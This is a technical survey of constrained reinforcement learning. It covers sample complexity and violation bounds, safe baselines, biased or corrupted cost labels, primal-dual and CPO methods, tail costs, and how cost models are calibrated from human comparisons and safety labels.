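How much data a guarantee takes depends on whether it tolerates small violations. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, compare two standards for the policy that an algorithm returns after training. Both require its reward to be within ε of the best possible. Relaxed feasibility allows its expected cost to reach d + ε, while strict feasibility requires it to stay within d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed is

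SAH³/ε² for relaxed feasibility, and SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) for strict feasibility,

where ξ is the largest slack that any policy has. The relaxed figure matches the known lower bound for learning without any constraint, so a constraint that tolerates small violations adds almost nothing to the data required. The strict figure is larger by a factor of H²/ξ². In episodes of 20 steps this factor is 4 if some policy has a slack of 10, but 400 if the largest slack is 1.

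Strict feasibility needs slack because estimates always contain some error. The algorithm deliberately underestimates costs by subtracting a margin, and compensates by training with a budget below d. If no policy has slack, none is guaranteed to meet the smaller budget. Under relaxed feasibility, the algorithm can set its internal budget slightly above d, so it doesn't need slack. The analysis assumes known costs, though Liu, Li and Yang say it extends easily to unknown ones.

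During learning, the counterpart of relaxed feasibility is a cumulative violation that grows like √K over K episodes, as in the linear-programming algorithms of Efroni and colleagues. These algorithms are optimistic about cost as well as reward, so they use the lower end of each cost confidence interval. An action passes if ĉ − ε ≤ d, in which case its true cost is at most d + 2ε. Since ε shrinks like 1/√n, which sums to at most 2√N over N uses, the total excess also grows like √N. With the simple 99% margin, one action can add at most about 650 to the violation in 10,000 uses and 6,500 in a million.

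### Why zero violation needs a known safe policy

A pessimistic algorithm with no data assigns the maximum cost to everything, so no policy passes its test. No other algorithm can guarantee a safe first policy without data either. Suppose there are two actions, one harmless and one with a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.05. Any first policy gives at least one action a probability of 0.5 or more, and the algorithm has no evidence about whether that action is the harmful one. If it is, the expected cost is at least 0.5. The Slater condition holds because always choosing the harmless action has zero cost, but the condition doesn't identify that action.

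*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) cites a general result by Bernasconi and colleagues (2022) that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both be safe in every episode with high probability and have regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The usual further assumption is a known baseline policy that satisfies the constraints with slack. In many applications, doing nothing is such a policy. For example, an office agent could never send or delete anything.

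A baseline lets the algorithm try policies that it can't yet show to be safe, by mixing. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use the following rule. If the baseline's cost is at most β and the new policy's pessimistic cost w exceeds the budget, the algorithm runs the baseline with probability

λ = (w − d) / (w − β),

and otherwise runs the new policy. With d = 0.05, β = 0.01 and w = 0.21, λ is 0.8, and the expected cost is at most 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.05. If the baseline's cost were 0.04, the new policy could run in only about 6% of episodes instead of 20%. The budget holds only on average over the random choice. In the episodes where the new policy does run, its expected cost may be as high as 0.21, and the theorem still counts no violation.

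A baseline with little slack therefore slows learning. The leading term of the regret bound that Yu and colleagues prove is inversely proportional to the baseline's slack, so a quarter of the slack means four times the bound. Zuo and Stradi show how much of this cost is unavoidable. Let ξ₀ be the baseline's slack and ξ the largest slack of any policy. For any algorithm that is safe in every episode, there are problems on which regret is at least of order

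√K/ξ + 1/(ξ₀ξ).

The second term comes from a more careful version of the two-action example. Two actions earn high reward, and the algorithm must learn from data which of them is safe. A policy that is safe in either case can give them a total probability of only about ξ₀/ξ, and telling them apart takes about 1/ξ² observations. With ξ₀ = 0.01 and ξ = 0.1, the algorithm needs about 100 observations but can try these actions in only about a tenth of the episodes, so it needs roughly 1,000 episodes and spends most of them on the baseline. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It uses mixing to search for a policy with at least half the largest possible slack, then adopts that policy as its new baseline.

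If a policy with slack exists but is unknown, some violation is inevitable, though the total need not keep growing. The 2025 paper by Stradi and colleagues bounds the sum of positive violations by a constant that doesn't depend on the number of episodes. The constant is of order 1/ξ⁴, where ξ is the slack, so halving the slack multiplies it by 16.

### Constraints at every step

When the limit applies to each action, the learner needs more than a safe policy. Amani and colleagues require a known safe action in every state, with a known cost below the threshold. Starting from these actions, their algorithm expands a set of actions whose pessimistic cost is below the threshold, and chooses only from that set. It assumes realizability, meaning here that the true cost is a linear function of known features. Readings for one action therefore carry information about others, so the algorithm doesn't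 need to try each action many times. Gaussian-process models also share information between actions when the cost function is smooth. If the linear model is used but the true cost isn't linear, the estimates have an error that no number of readings removes.

The designer doesn't need to know the safe action's exact cost. The algorithm can estimate it by playing the action between 16 ln K / g² and 64 ln K / g² times, where K is the number of episodes and g is the gap between the action's cost and the threshold. With 10,000 episodes and a gap of 0.5, this takes between about 590 and 2,360 plays. With a gap of 0.1, it takes at least about 14,700 plays, which is more than the number of episodes, so the algorithm would only ever play the safe action.

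*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a known safe action by allowing violations during exploration. Its bound on the total excess over the threshold grows like √K in general, but only like a power of log K if every action above the threshold exceeds it by some fixed amount. The algorithm permanently discards an action once the lower end of its confidence interval is above the threshold. With the simple margin, an action that exceeds the threshold by 0.1 typically lasts about 265 trials, for a total excess of about 26. If its average reading is as far below its true cost as the margin allows, it lasts about 1,060 trials, for a total of about 106. The algorithm must also discard actions whose own costs are acceptable but which can lead to states where every option is unsafe, and finding these outcomes can take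 a long time if they are rare.

When the noise averages to zero, what an algorithm can guarantee about the true cost depends on what it knows at the start:

| Known at the start | Bound on true violations | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy meets the budget, but not which one | The sum of positive violations grows like √K | Efroni and colleagues |
| Some policy has slack, but not which one | The sum of positive violations stays below a constant | Stradi and colleagues (2025) |
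| A particular policy with slack | No policy exceeds the budget | Yu and colleagues; Zuo and Stradi |
| Some policy is safe at every step, but not which one | The total excess over the threshold grows like √K, or more slowly if there is a fixed gap | Zuo and colleagues |
| A safe action in every state | No action exceeds the threshold | Amani and colleagues |

### When the errors do not average out

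All of these results depend on the mean of the readings being the true cost. If it isn't, the confidence intervals shrink around the wrong number. Suppose the office reviewers miss one harmful task in five, so the labelled rate of harm is only 80% of the true rate. An algorithm that keeps the labelled rate plus its margin at 5% allows a true rate of (5% − margin) / 0.8. After 5,000 labels the margin is about 2.3 points and the true rate about 3.4%, so an audit at that stage would find the policy within budget. After about 26,500 labels the true rate reaches 5%, and after a million it is about 6%. More data makes the policy less safe because it shrinks the margin that was compensating for the bias.

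Several theorems measure how violations grow when the readings are not trustworthy. In Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, the distribution of costs can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. For a single constraint, the corruption of the costs is

C = min_g Σ_k ‖E[g_k] − g‖₁,

where g_k is the cost that the algorithm may observe in episode k, g is any fixed cost function, and the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences over all state-action pairs. C is therefore the total distance between the observed costs and the single fixed cost function that fits them best. If C is known, the algorithm widens each confidence interval by C/n + C/K. The first addition reflects the fact that corruption totalling C can shift an average of n readings by at most C/n. Regret and the sum of positive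 violations both grow like √K + C, ignoring logarithms. The same order holds when C is unknown, with an algorithm that runs several copies of itself with different guesses for C and learns which to follow.

Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, give explicit constants for problems with a single state, in which the learner sees the cost of every action after each round. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of positive violations over T rounds is at most

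2 + 2C + C ln T + 16√(T ln(TNm/δ)),

where N is the number of actions and m the number of constraints. With a million rounds, ten actions, one constraint and δ = 0.01, the noise term is about 72,800, or 0.073 per round, and each unit of corruption adds about 15.8. If a batch of bad labels shifts the cost of one action by up to 1 for 1,000 rounds, C is at most 1,000, and the bound rises by at most 0.016 per round. Since C stays fixed after the bad batch ends, its share of the average goes to zero as the rounds continue. If the costs keep changing, C can grow in proportion to T and the bound becomes useless. This is consistent with a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues, which shows that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than T when the constraints change arbitrarily.

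The effect of a wrong guess for C depends on the algorithm. The algorithm in the 2024 paper by Stradi and colleagues is optimistic about cost, so an overestimate of C makes it accept more policies and enlarges the violation bound. An underestimate leaves the violation bound unchanged but may make the algorithm exclude the best policy and lose reward. If a pessimistic algorithm underestimates C, the upper end of its cost interval can fall below the true cost, and the guarantee of zero violation then fails.

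Constant bias does not count as corruption under this definition. If reviewers always miss the same fifth of harmful tasks, the labels fit a fixed cost function perfectly and C = 0. The theorem then guarantees only that violations of the labeled cost grow like √K. If the labels understate the expected cost of every episode's policy by b, the violations missing from the labels can total bK, as with the uniform error in the previous section. The average true violation can therefore stay at b even as the average violation in the labels shrinks like 1/√K. For a policy that these reviewers judge to be exactly at the limit, b is 1.25 percentage points, or 1,250 harmful tasks over budget in every 100,000.

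A designer who knows an upper limit on b can restore zero violation by permanently adding that limit to the margin, at least when no state-action pair's readings are too low by more than b. This is another form of the tightened budget from the previous section. A baseline that must pass the same test now needs slack greater than b.

Without such a limit, no algorithm can learn the bias from the labels alone. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1, a harmless alternative earns nothing, and the cost budget is 0.05. In one world, the first action's true cost is 0.04 and the labels are unbiased. In another, its true cost is 0.06, but reviewers miss a third of the harm, so the labels again average 0.04. Because the labels look the same in both worlds, any algorithm behaves the same way in both. To stay within budget in the second world, it can take the rewarding action at most five-sixths of the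 time. In the first world, where it could safely take that action every time, it therefore loses at least a sixth of the reward, no matter how many labels it collects.

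## Lagrange multipliers and trust regions under a biased cost

Many of the algorithms in the previous section keep a separate estimate for every state and action, which is impractical when the policy is a large neural network. Designers usually train such policies with primal-dual methods, which penalize cost with an adjustable weight, or trust-region methods, which limit how far one update can move the policy. Both adjust the policy until the measured cost meets the budget, so if the measurement is biased, the true cost ends up above or below the budget.

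### The primal-dual loop

The price on cost is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. For a given λ, the constrained problem becomes the unconstrained one of maximising

J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

Each round of the loop, which Safe RLHF also uses for language models, has three steps:

1. Train the policy on the combined reward r − λc.
2. Run the policy and estimate its expected total cost, Ĵ_c.
3. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d)), where η is a step size.

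The multiplier rises while measured cost is over budget and falls while it is under. It never goes below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the policy for incurring cost.

In the office agent example, the harm budget is 5% and one task in five offers a harmful shortcut. Suppose the shortcut earns one extra unit of reward. The best policy always takes the shortcut when λ is below 1, doing harm in 20% of tasks, and never takes it when λ is above 1. With η = 1, λ rises by 0.15 after a round with shortcuts and falls by 0.05 after a round without. It therefore hovers around 1, with three harmless rounds for every harmful one, so average harm equals the 5% budget.

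Now suppose the classifier misses one in five harmful shortcuts. A round with shortcuts has a measured harm rate of 16%, so λ rises by only 0.11 and hovers around 1.25. Five rounds in sixteen now use shortcuts, and the true harm rate is 6.25%, but the loop appears to have worked because the measured average is still 5%.

The same thing happens in general. Because taking the maximum with zero can only raise λ, each update satisfies λ_{k+1} ≥ λ_k + η(Ĵ_c(π_k) − d). Adding up K updates and rearranging gives

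(1/K) Σ Ĵ_c(π_k) ≤ d + (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK).

As long as λ stays bounded, the last term goes to zero and the average measured cost falls within the budget. Independent zero-mean errors in Ĵ_c have little effect, because λ sums many estimates and the errors largely cancel. But if every estimate is too low by b, the inequality only limits the true average cost to d + b, and the loop settles at that limit, b over budget, when more reward comes with more harm.

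The relaxed-feasibility theorem of Liu, Li and Yang has a matching structure. It bounds total violation over K episodes by the sum of an estimation error that grows like √K, the loop's optimisation error, and a term Kτ that arises because the algorithm deliberately raises its budget by τ. A cost bias of b would add Kb, and lowering the training budget by b would cancel that term.

### Slack under the cost model

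Strong duality is the theorem that penalising cost at the right λ gives the same optimal value as imposing the constraint. It applies to a learned cost ĉ just as it does to the true cost, provided some policy has expected cost under ĉ strictly below the budget. A model that underestimates cost makes this condition easier to satisfy, so the training loop may converge reliably to a policy that exceeds the budget under the true cost.

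Slack also limits the multiplier. Let λ\* be the right multiplier, J_r\* the best constrained reward, and π̄ a policy with slack ξ. The penalised objective at λ\* never exceeds J_r\*, so J_r(π̄) + λ\*ξ ≤ J_r\*. With rewards between 0 and 1, it follows that

λ\* ≤ (J_r\* − J_r(π̄))/ξ ≤ 1/((1 − γ)ξ).

With γ = 0.99 and a slack of ξ = 10, the optimal multiplier λ\* is at most 10. Algorithms use this bound to cap the multiplier. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, set the cap at 2/((1 − γ)ξ), which is 20 here. *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) uses a similar cap for problems that limit the long-run average cost.

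An overestimate can remove the slack. Suppose the classifier flags at least 6% of tasks whatever the agent does. No policy can then meet the 5% budget as measured, so every update adds at least 0.01η to λ. With η = 1, λ reaches a cap of 20 within 2,000 updates. The agent will then give up as much as 20 units of reward to avoid one flag, even a false one, and the theorem gives no guarantee about the result.

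When ĉ overestimates cost, the multiplier can stick at its cap, which is at least a visible warning. An underestimate produces no such warning. The multiplier can also stick because the cap is too low. For example, if the designer computes the cap from a true slack of 10 when the slack under ĉ is only 1, the right multiplier may be as high as 100. A loop capped at 20 may then exceed the budget even when cost is measured by ĉ.

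### The price of a tighter budget

Tightening the budget protects against a known limit on underestimation, and the multiplier bounds how much reward this costs. Let λ′ be the right multiplier for the tightened budget d − Δ. For any policy π that meets the original budget, J_c(π) − d is zero or negative, so

J_r(π) ≤ J_r(π) − λ′(J_c(π) − d) = [J_r(π) − λ′(J_c(π) − (d − Δ))] + λ′Δ.

The expression in square brackets is at most the best reward under the tightened budget. Tightening therefore loses at most λ′Δ.

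Suppose the budget is 15 and some policy has a measured cost of 5, so the slack is 10. If the cost model underestimates by up to 0.02 per step and γ = 0.99, the budget must be tightened by 0.02/(1 − γ) = 2, which leaves a slack of 8. The multiplier is then at most 100/8 = 12.5, so tightening loses at most 12.5 × 2 = 25 out of a maximum reward of 100.

A different argument improves this to 20. Running the policy with slack a fifth of the time, and the best policy otherwise, lowers the cost by at least 2 and loses at most a fifth of the reward. If the policy with slack earns only 10 less than the best one, the loss is at most 2. But with an original slack of 3, tightening by 2 could reduce the reward by two-thirds, and with a slack below 2, the tightened problem may have no solution.

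These figures are relative to the best policy that is safe according to ĉ. The possible loss relative to the best truly safe policy is larger if ĉ can also be 2 too high. A policy with a true cost of 15 may then have a measured cost of 17, which must fall by 4 to meet the training budget of 13. If the slack of 10 is instead measured under c\*, the same mixing argument allows a loss of up to 40.

### Approximation error in linear models

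When the function class doesn't contain c\*, ĉ has an error that more data can't remove. Its effect is visible in linear CMDPs, where the rewards, costs and next-state probabilities are all linear in known features of the state and action.

Liu, Yang and Vaswani combine a planner, which finds a good policy for a given λ, with an evaluator, which estimates that policy's total cost. Suppose the evaluator's error is at most f, and so is the planner's shortfall relative to the size of the combined reward. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting mixture policy loses at most 4f in reward and violates the constraint by at most 6f. Tightening the training budget by 4f removes the violation, but the bound on lost reward becomes 16f/((1 − γ)ξ), and f must be at most ξ/6.

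With γ = 0.99, a slack of 10 and f = 0.1, the relaxed version allows a loss of 0.4 and a violation of 0.6, while the strict version allows a loss of 16 and no violation. The proof's settings require 400 million updates of λ, so following them is hardly practical.

The error f shrinks with more samples from the simulator, and halving it takes about four times as many. However, Liu, Yang and Vaswani assume that the cost is known and exactly linear. Suppose the true cost isn't linear, but a linear ĉ is never off by more than ε. The theorem still applies to ĉ, and by the transfer identity the violation under c\* is at most

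6f + ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.02, this is 2.6 when f = 0.1, and unlimited data reduce it only to 2.

Finding that ĉ is also hard. Suppose the designer fits a linear cost by weighted least squares, using exact costs at the small, well-spread set of state-action pairs that the algorithm samples. Even if the best linear function is within ε of c\* everywhere, the fitted one can be wrong by as much as ε(1 + √(2n)), where n is the number of features. This bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the paper's condition on how well the sampled pairs cover the features. With 50 features and ε = 0.02, the error can reach 0.22 per step, or 22 in total.

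If the probabilities of next states aren't linear either, the misfit becomes part of f, which the bound multiplies by six. A permanent error of 2 in f would also rule out the strict version, which needs f below about 1.67 when the slack is 10.

*Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) defines similar errors for more general policies. One is the error of the critic, the learned function that predicts future reward or cost. Another comes from the limits of the policy class and, according to the paper, stays very small for rich neural networks. But these errors are measured against the cost signal the algorithm receives, so a critic that perfectly predicts the total of ĉ has no error even if ĉ misses half of the harm.

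### Mixtures and neural policies

A guarantee for a mixture policy does not cover each policy in it. In the shortcut example with an accurate classifier, the mixture does harm in 5% of tasks, but each policy in it does harm in either 20% or none. If the firm draws one policy at random and keeps it for a year, it has a one-in-four chance of a 20% harm rate. It gets a 5% rate reliably only if it draws a new policy for each task. When the cost is biased, the mixture's true cost also depends on the average error over all its policies, and a miss rate measured on the last policy alone may not be close to that average.

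Other algorithms make the last policy converge. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) does this by adding a term to the objective, weighted by τ, that favours random behaviour. One part of the loss in reward is at most τ ln(A)/(1 − γ), where A is the number of actions. With ten actions, τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.23. The rest of the loss shrinks as the multiplier approaches its limit. The firm then no longer has to draw a policy at random, but the guarantee still concerns whichever cost the algorithm was given.

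Neural network policies weaken the theorem's guarantee further. Strong duality relies on the fact that any mixture of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. A network of fixed size may not be able to represent that policy, so the penalised and constrained problems can have different optimal values. Gradient training may also stop at a policy that is only locally optimal.

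In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) prove convergence to an approximate KKT point, where the gradient of the penalised objective is nearly zero and the measured violation is at most ε. A policy at such a point is not guaranteed to earn a high reward. Their bound on the number of steps grows like 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64. The constraint in the theorem is a local approximation to the real one.

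CSPO also adds an immediate correction whenever measured cost exceeds the budget, because λ responds to violations only after a delay. If the cost model underestimates cost by b, this correction starts only when the true cost is more than b over budget.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a Lagrangian policy is safe only in the limit, with little assurance about the policies run during training. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) had already proposed a method, CPO, in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that was meant to keep every policy close to the budget.

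CPO predicts the cost of a new policy from data that the current one, π_k, has collected. It uses the cost advantage A_c(s, a), which is how much action a raises expected future cost compared with π_k's usual behaviour in state s. Each update maximises a similar prediction of reward subject to

J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d,

where the average is over states that π_k visits and actions that the new policy chooses. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, so the prediction is inexact. CPO limits the inexactness with a trust region, which keeps the average KL divergence between the two policies below a step size δ. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy then satisfies

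J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ α / (1 − γ)²,

where α is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state.

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and α = 1, the extra term is about 1,400. If costs lie between 0 and 1, no policy's total discounted cost can exceed 100, so the bound excludes no policy, even with exact costs. Reducing the extra term to 1 with the same α would require a step size δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

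CPO did much better in experiments than this worst case suggests. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in circles without leaving a safe area and to collect apples without touching bombs. In the simpler environments, CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit. A primal-dual baseline eventually met the limit in most cases but exceeded it during training. Starting the baseline with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations with the simplest robot but could greatly reduce reward.

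In these experiments, Achiam and colleagues also made early use of a learned cost. To leave a margin for approximation errors, they added a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the known cost, which generally brought the true cost closer to the limit. Because the learned part is never negative, its errors can reduce reward but can't bring the total below the known cost, a protection that designers lack when their only cost is a classifier.

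CPO's theorem also leaves out errors in estimated cost advantages and expected costs. Tangri and Calliess (2026) point this out in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* and note that their own bounds leave them out too. If the estimate of J_c(π_k) is too low by e₀ and the estimated average advantage is too low by e, the upper bound on the new policy's cost must rise by e₀ + e/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.99, an average advantage error of 0.02 adds 2 to the bound.

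That addition is relative to the cost the critic was trained on. If this cost is ĉ, and ĉ understates the new policy's total by b, the limit on true cost rises by a further b. CPO runs the new policy after each update and measures its cost again, so a bad prediction by the critic shows up in the next round. But the new measurement also uses ĉ, so it doesn't reveal the harm that ĉ misses.

### What a limit on average cost misses

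Even with an exact cost, a policy can meet its budget on average and far exceed it in a few episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but the worst ten episodes each reach four times the budget. A multiplier that responds only to the average gets the same update from this policy as from one with a cost of 10 in every episode.

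In October 2026 they reported how five common algorithms behave on simulated navigation tasks, in which a robot must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The budget was 25 per episode, and each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. They ran each final policy for 100 new episodes and averaged the results over one to four training runs. The table gives some of the results.

| Algorithm | Task | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of worst tenth |
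|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |

Across all the combinations tested, the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the multiples cannot be attributed solely to constraining the average instead of the tail. The CPO result shows that a policy can meet the average constraint and still have very costly episodes, since its average of 19 was within budget but its worst tenth cost 139. On another task, PointPush1, SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of only 8, but its worst tenth averaged 76.

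Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint. One pursues reward only in states from which a critic predicts the agent can stay safe, and another gives the policy its remaining budget as an input. The other two set the multiplier from the worst recent episodes, and one of these also predicts the distribution of future costs for each action. On PointGoal1, reward collapsed before the cost of the worst tenth of episodes came close to the budget.

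Tail costs were easier to control when simulated robots ran under a speed limit than when they navigated. A method that penalises predicted tail costs kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget in every training run on three of the four running tasks. Simpler variants succeeded on both running tasks they were tested on, as did ordinary Lagrangian methods with lower internal budgets in single runs. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail control depends on whether the policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Some methods failed on running tasks, but each running task had at least one method that succeeded, while no method succeeded on any navigation task, so the experiments can't separate this explanation from other differences between the two kinds of task.

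The simulator supplied the costs in all these experiments, so a learned cost model would add its own errors. These can affect the tail much more than the average. If ĉ misestimates an episode's total cost by 2 on average, the average cost is off by at most 2, but the average over the worst tenth of episodes can be off by 20, because all the error may fall in those episodes.

Tangri and Calliess limit the probability that an episode's cost C exceeds a threshold ℓ. They use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

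P(C ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²) for t > 0.

By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that an episode's cost exceeds 25 stays below 10% if σ ≤ (25 − μ)/3. A policy with a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 just meets this condition. But if ĉ records only half of each episode's harm, a true cost of 25 is measured as 12.5. With a measured mean of 10 and standard deviation of 5, the inequality then guarantees only that at most 80% of episodes reach a true cost of 25.

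Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that when the constraint limits the largest cost along a trajectory, strong duality can fail even if some policy satisfies the constraint with slack. The primal-dual loop may then miss the constrained optimum even with the best possible multiplier.

### Uncertainty about the cost itself

Robust CMDPs require the policy to meet its budget under every model in an uncertainty set, but in most of this work the models differ only in their transition probabilities. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025), for example, assumes that the constraint signal is fixed and deterministic. Its guarantee covers a robot whose wheels slip more than in the simulator, but not a classifier that misses a kind of harm.

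Uncertain dynamics also make the problem harder to solve. The worst-case model depends on the policy, so blending two policies no longer blends their worst-case costs in a simple way, and strong duality can fail even when some policy satisfies the constraint with slack. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the primal-dual loop with an algorithm that, at each step, reduces the larger of the worst constraint violation and a scaled-down version of the main objective. If the designer knows how much slack the optimal policy has, the algorithm provably returns a policy that meets the worst-case constraint. Ganguly and Ghosh show that the best policy may also need to depend on how much of the cost budget has been used, which is unnecessary in an ordinary CMDP.

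An uncertainty set over costs avoids the duality problem. For any given cost function, the expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure. The worst case over a set of cost functions is then a maximum of linear functions, which is convex, so strong duality still holds if some policy strictly satisfies the constraint under that worst case. In the simplest set, the true cost of each state-action pair lies within w(s, a) of ĉ(s, a). The worst case is then always ĉ + w, so the robust problem is an ordinary CMDP with a pessimistic cost estimate.

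Choosing a set that contains c\* is the hardest step. *Trading Safety Versus Performance* (2015), which concerns robot swarms, adds an unknown error to each constraint cost and uses "budgeted" intervals. Such sets limit both each error and the total error, assuming that not every cost will be wrong at once. Suppose an office agent divides its time evenly among 1,000 state-action pairs that the classifier scores as harmless, and the set allows any 20 of them to be harmful. With γ = 0.99, the worst case adds 2 to the total cost. But if the classifier misses every harmful calendar invitation, and these make up 200 of the pairs, the errors actually add 20.

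A set that covers this mistake has to include cost functions under which a whole category of actions is harmful. The designer could include every cost function that agrees with the labels collected so far. But without further assumptions, any unlabelled action might then be harmful, so the robust policy would have to keep its total use of unlabelled actions within the cost budget. To loosen this limit, the designer must rule out some patterns of error, either by assuming something about the form of c\* or by collecting labels for those actions.

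## What human comparisons and safety labels can reveal about cost

When harm is a matter of human judgement, the designer has to fit the cost model to what people say or do. People can say which of two answers is more harmful, label an answer or a whole episode as safe or unsafe, or demonstrate safe behaviour. No amount of any one kind of evidence fully determines c\*.

### Comparisons and the missing zero point

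The standard model of comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. For a prompt x and two answers a and a′, it assumes that

P(a judged more harmful than a′) = σ(c\*(x, a) − c\*(x, a′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If two answers have equal costs, people pick each one as worse half the time. They pick the costlier answer as worse 73% of the time when the costs differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. The unit of cost therefore depends on how consistently people judge. If they never made mistakes, we could learn only the order of the costs from their comparisons.

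Now add any quantity b(x) to the cost of every answer to prompt x. The difference between two answers becomes

[c\*(x, a) + b(x)] − [c\*(x, a′) + b(x)] = c\*(x, a) − c\*(x, a′),

so every comparison has the same probability as before. But the expected cost of every policy changes by the average of b(x), so a policy can satisfy "average cost ≤ 0" under one version and violate it under the other.

Suppose the office agent receives two requests equally often. The client who asks for project files is entitled to them in world 1 but not in world 2, where even a summary would leak confidential information, which adds 6 to both costs.

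| Request | Answer | Cost in world 1 | Cost in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a supplier | Short reply | −3 | −3 |
| Reply to a supplier | Detailed reply | −1 | −1 |
| Send project files | Summary only | −2 | 4 |
| Send project files | Whole folder | 1 | 7 |

In both worlds, 88% of reviewers find the detailed reply worse than the short one, and 95% find the whole folder worse than the summary. In world 1, even the policy that always picks the worse answer has an average cost of 0, so every policy meets the limit. In world 2, the most careful policy has an average cost of 0.5, so no policy meets it. No number of these comparisons can show which world the firm is in. Comparing answers across requests would still leave one constant in b(x) unknown.

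The zero point of a fitted cost model comes from the designer's assumptions. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) study a policy that must guarantee one group a minimum level of welfare, and they learn the welfare function from comparisons. They assume that welfare is linear in known features and that no combination of these features depends on the prompt alone. Under these assumptions, only one welfare function fits the comparison probabilities. If true welfare also contains an offset that the features can't express, the fitted function can match every comparison and still have the wrong level. They therefore require the designer to state the minimum on the same calibrated scale as the true welfare function.

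### Two ways to fix the level

One solution is to ask for absolute labels as well. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, collects comparisons of harmfulness and also a safe or unsafe label for each answer. As *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* explains, such a label amounts to a comparison with an imaginary answer that sits exactly at the threshold and has a cost of 0. The probability of an "unsafe" label is then σ(c(x, a)), and each label adds a term

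−log σ(s · ĉ(x, a))

to the training loss, where s is 1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. Adding b(x) now changes the fit. In the example, reviewers would label the summary unsafe 12% of the time in world 1 and 98% of the time in world 2, so a handful of labels would distinguish the two.

These labels set zero cost at the point where half the reviewers object. A limit of 0 on average cost does not limit how often the agent does harm, because very safe answers offset unsafe ones. If a quarter of answers have a cost of 5 and the rest a cost of −3, the average is −1, but reviewers would label about 28% of answers unsafe. To limit the share of unsafe answers, the firm should average σ(ĉ) instead of ĉ. In a language-model test in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, a model trained only to be helpful already had an average learned cost of −0.57, so a limit of 0 would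 not have constrained it.

The other solution is a budget relative to a reference policy π₀:

J_c(π) − J_c(π₀) ≤ Δ.

Both policies face the same prompts, so b(x) adds the same amount to both terms and cancels. Suppose the reference policy in the example picks each answer half the time. Its average cost is −1.25 in world 1 and 1.75 in world 2, and the most careful policy improves on it by 1.25 in both. But as Latham and Moharrami point out, a limit relative to the reference policy is a different constraint from an absolute limit. In world 2 the improved policy is still over the absolute limit, and a policy that is no worse than a harmful reference may be just as harmful. The firm could convert one limit into the other if it knew the reference policy's average cost, but it can't learn that from comparisons.

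The cancellation can also fail in tasks with many steps. If people compare actions within the same state, the unknown offset b(s) depends on the state, so two policies that visit different states accumulate different total offsets. Comparing whole trajectories from the same starting state avoids this problem.

### Safe by the learned cost, unsafe by the true one

Absolute labels set the zero point but don't measure how bad a violation is. Suppose the budget is 20, nine episodes in ten have a cost of 10, and the tenth has a cost of 200. The average cost is 29, which is over budget, yet 90% of episodes are labeled "safe". A cost model that assigns −1 to safe episodes and 2 to unsafe ones classifies every episode correctly, but its average is −0.7, which meets a limit of 0.

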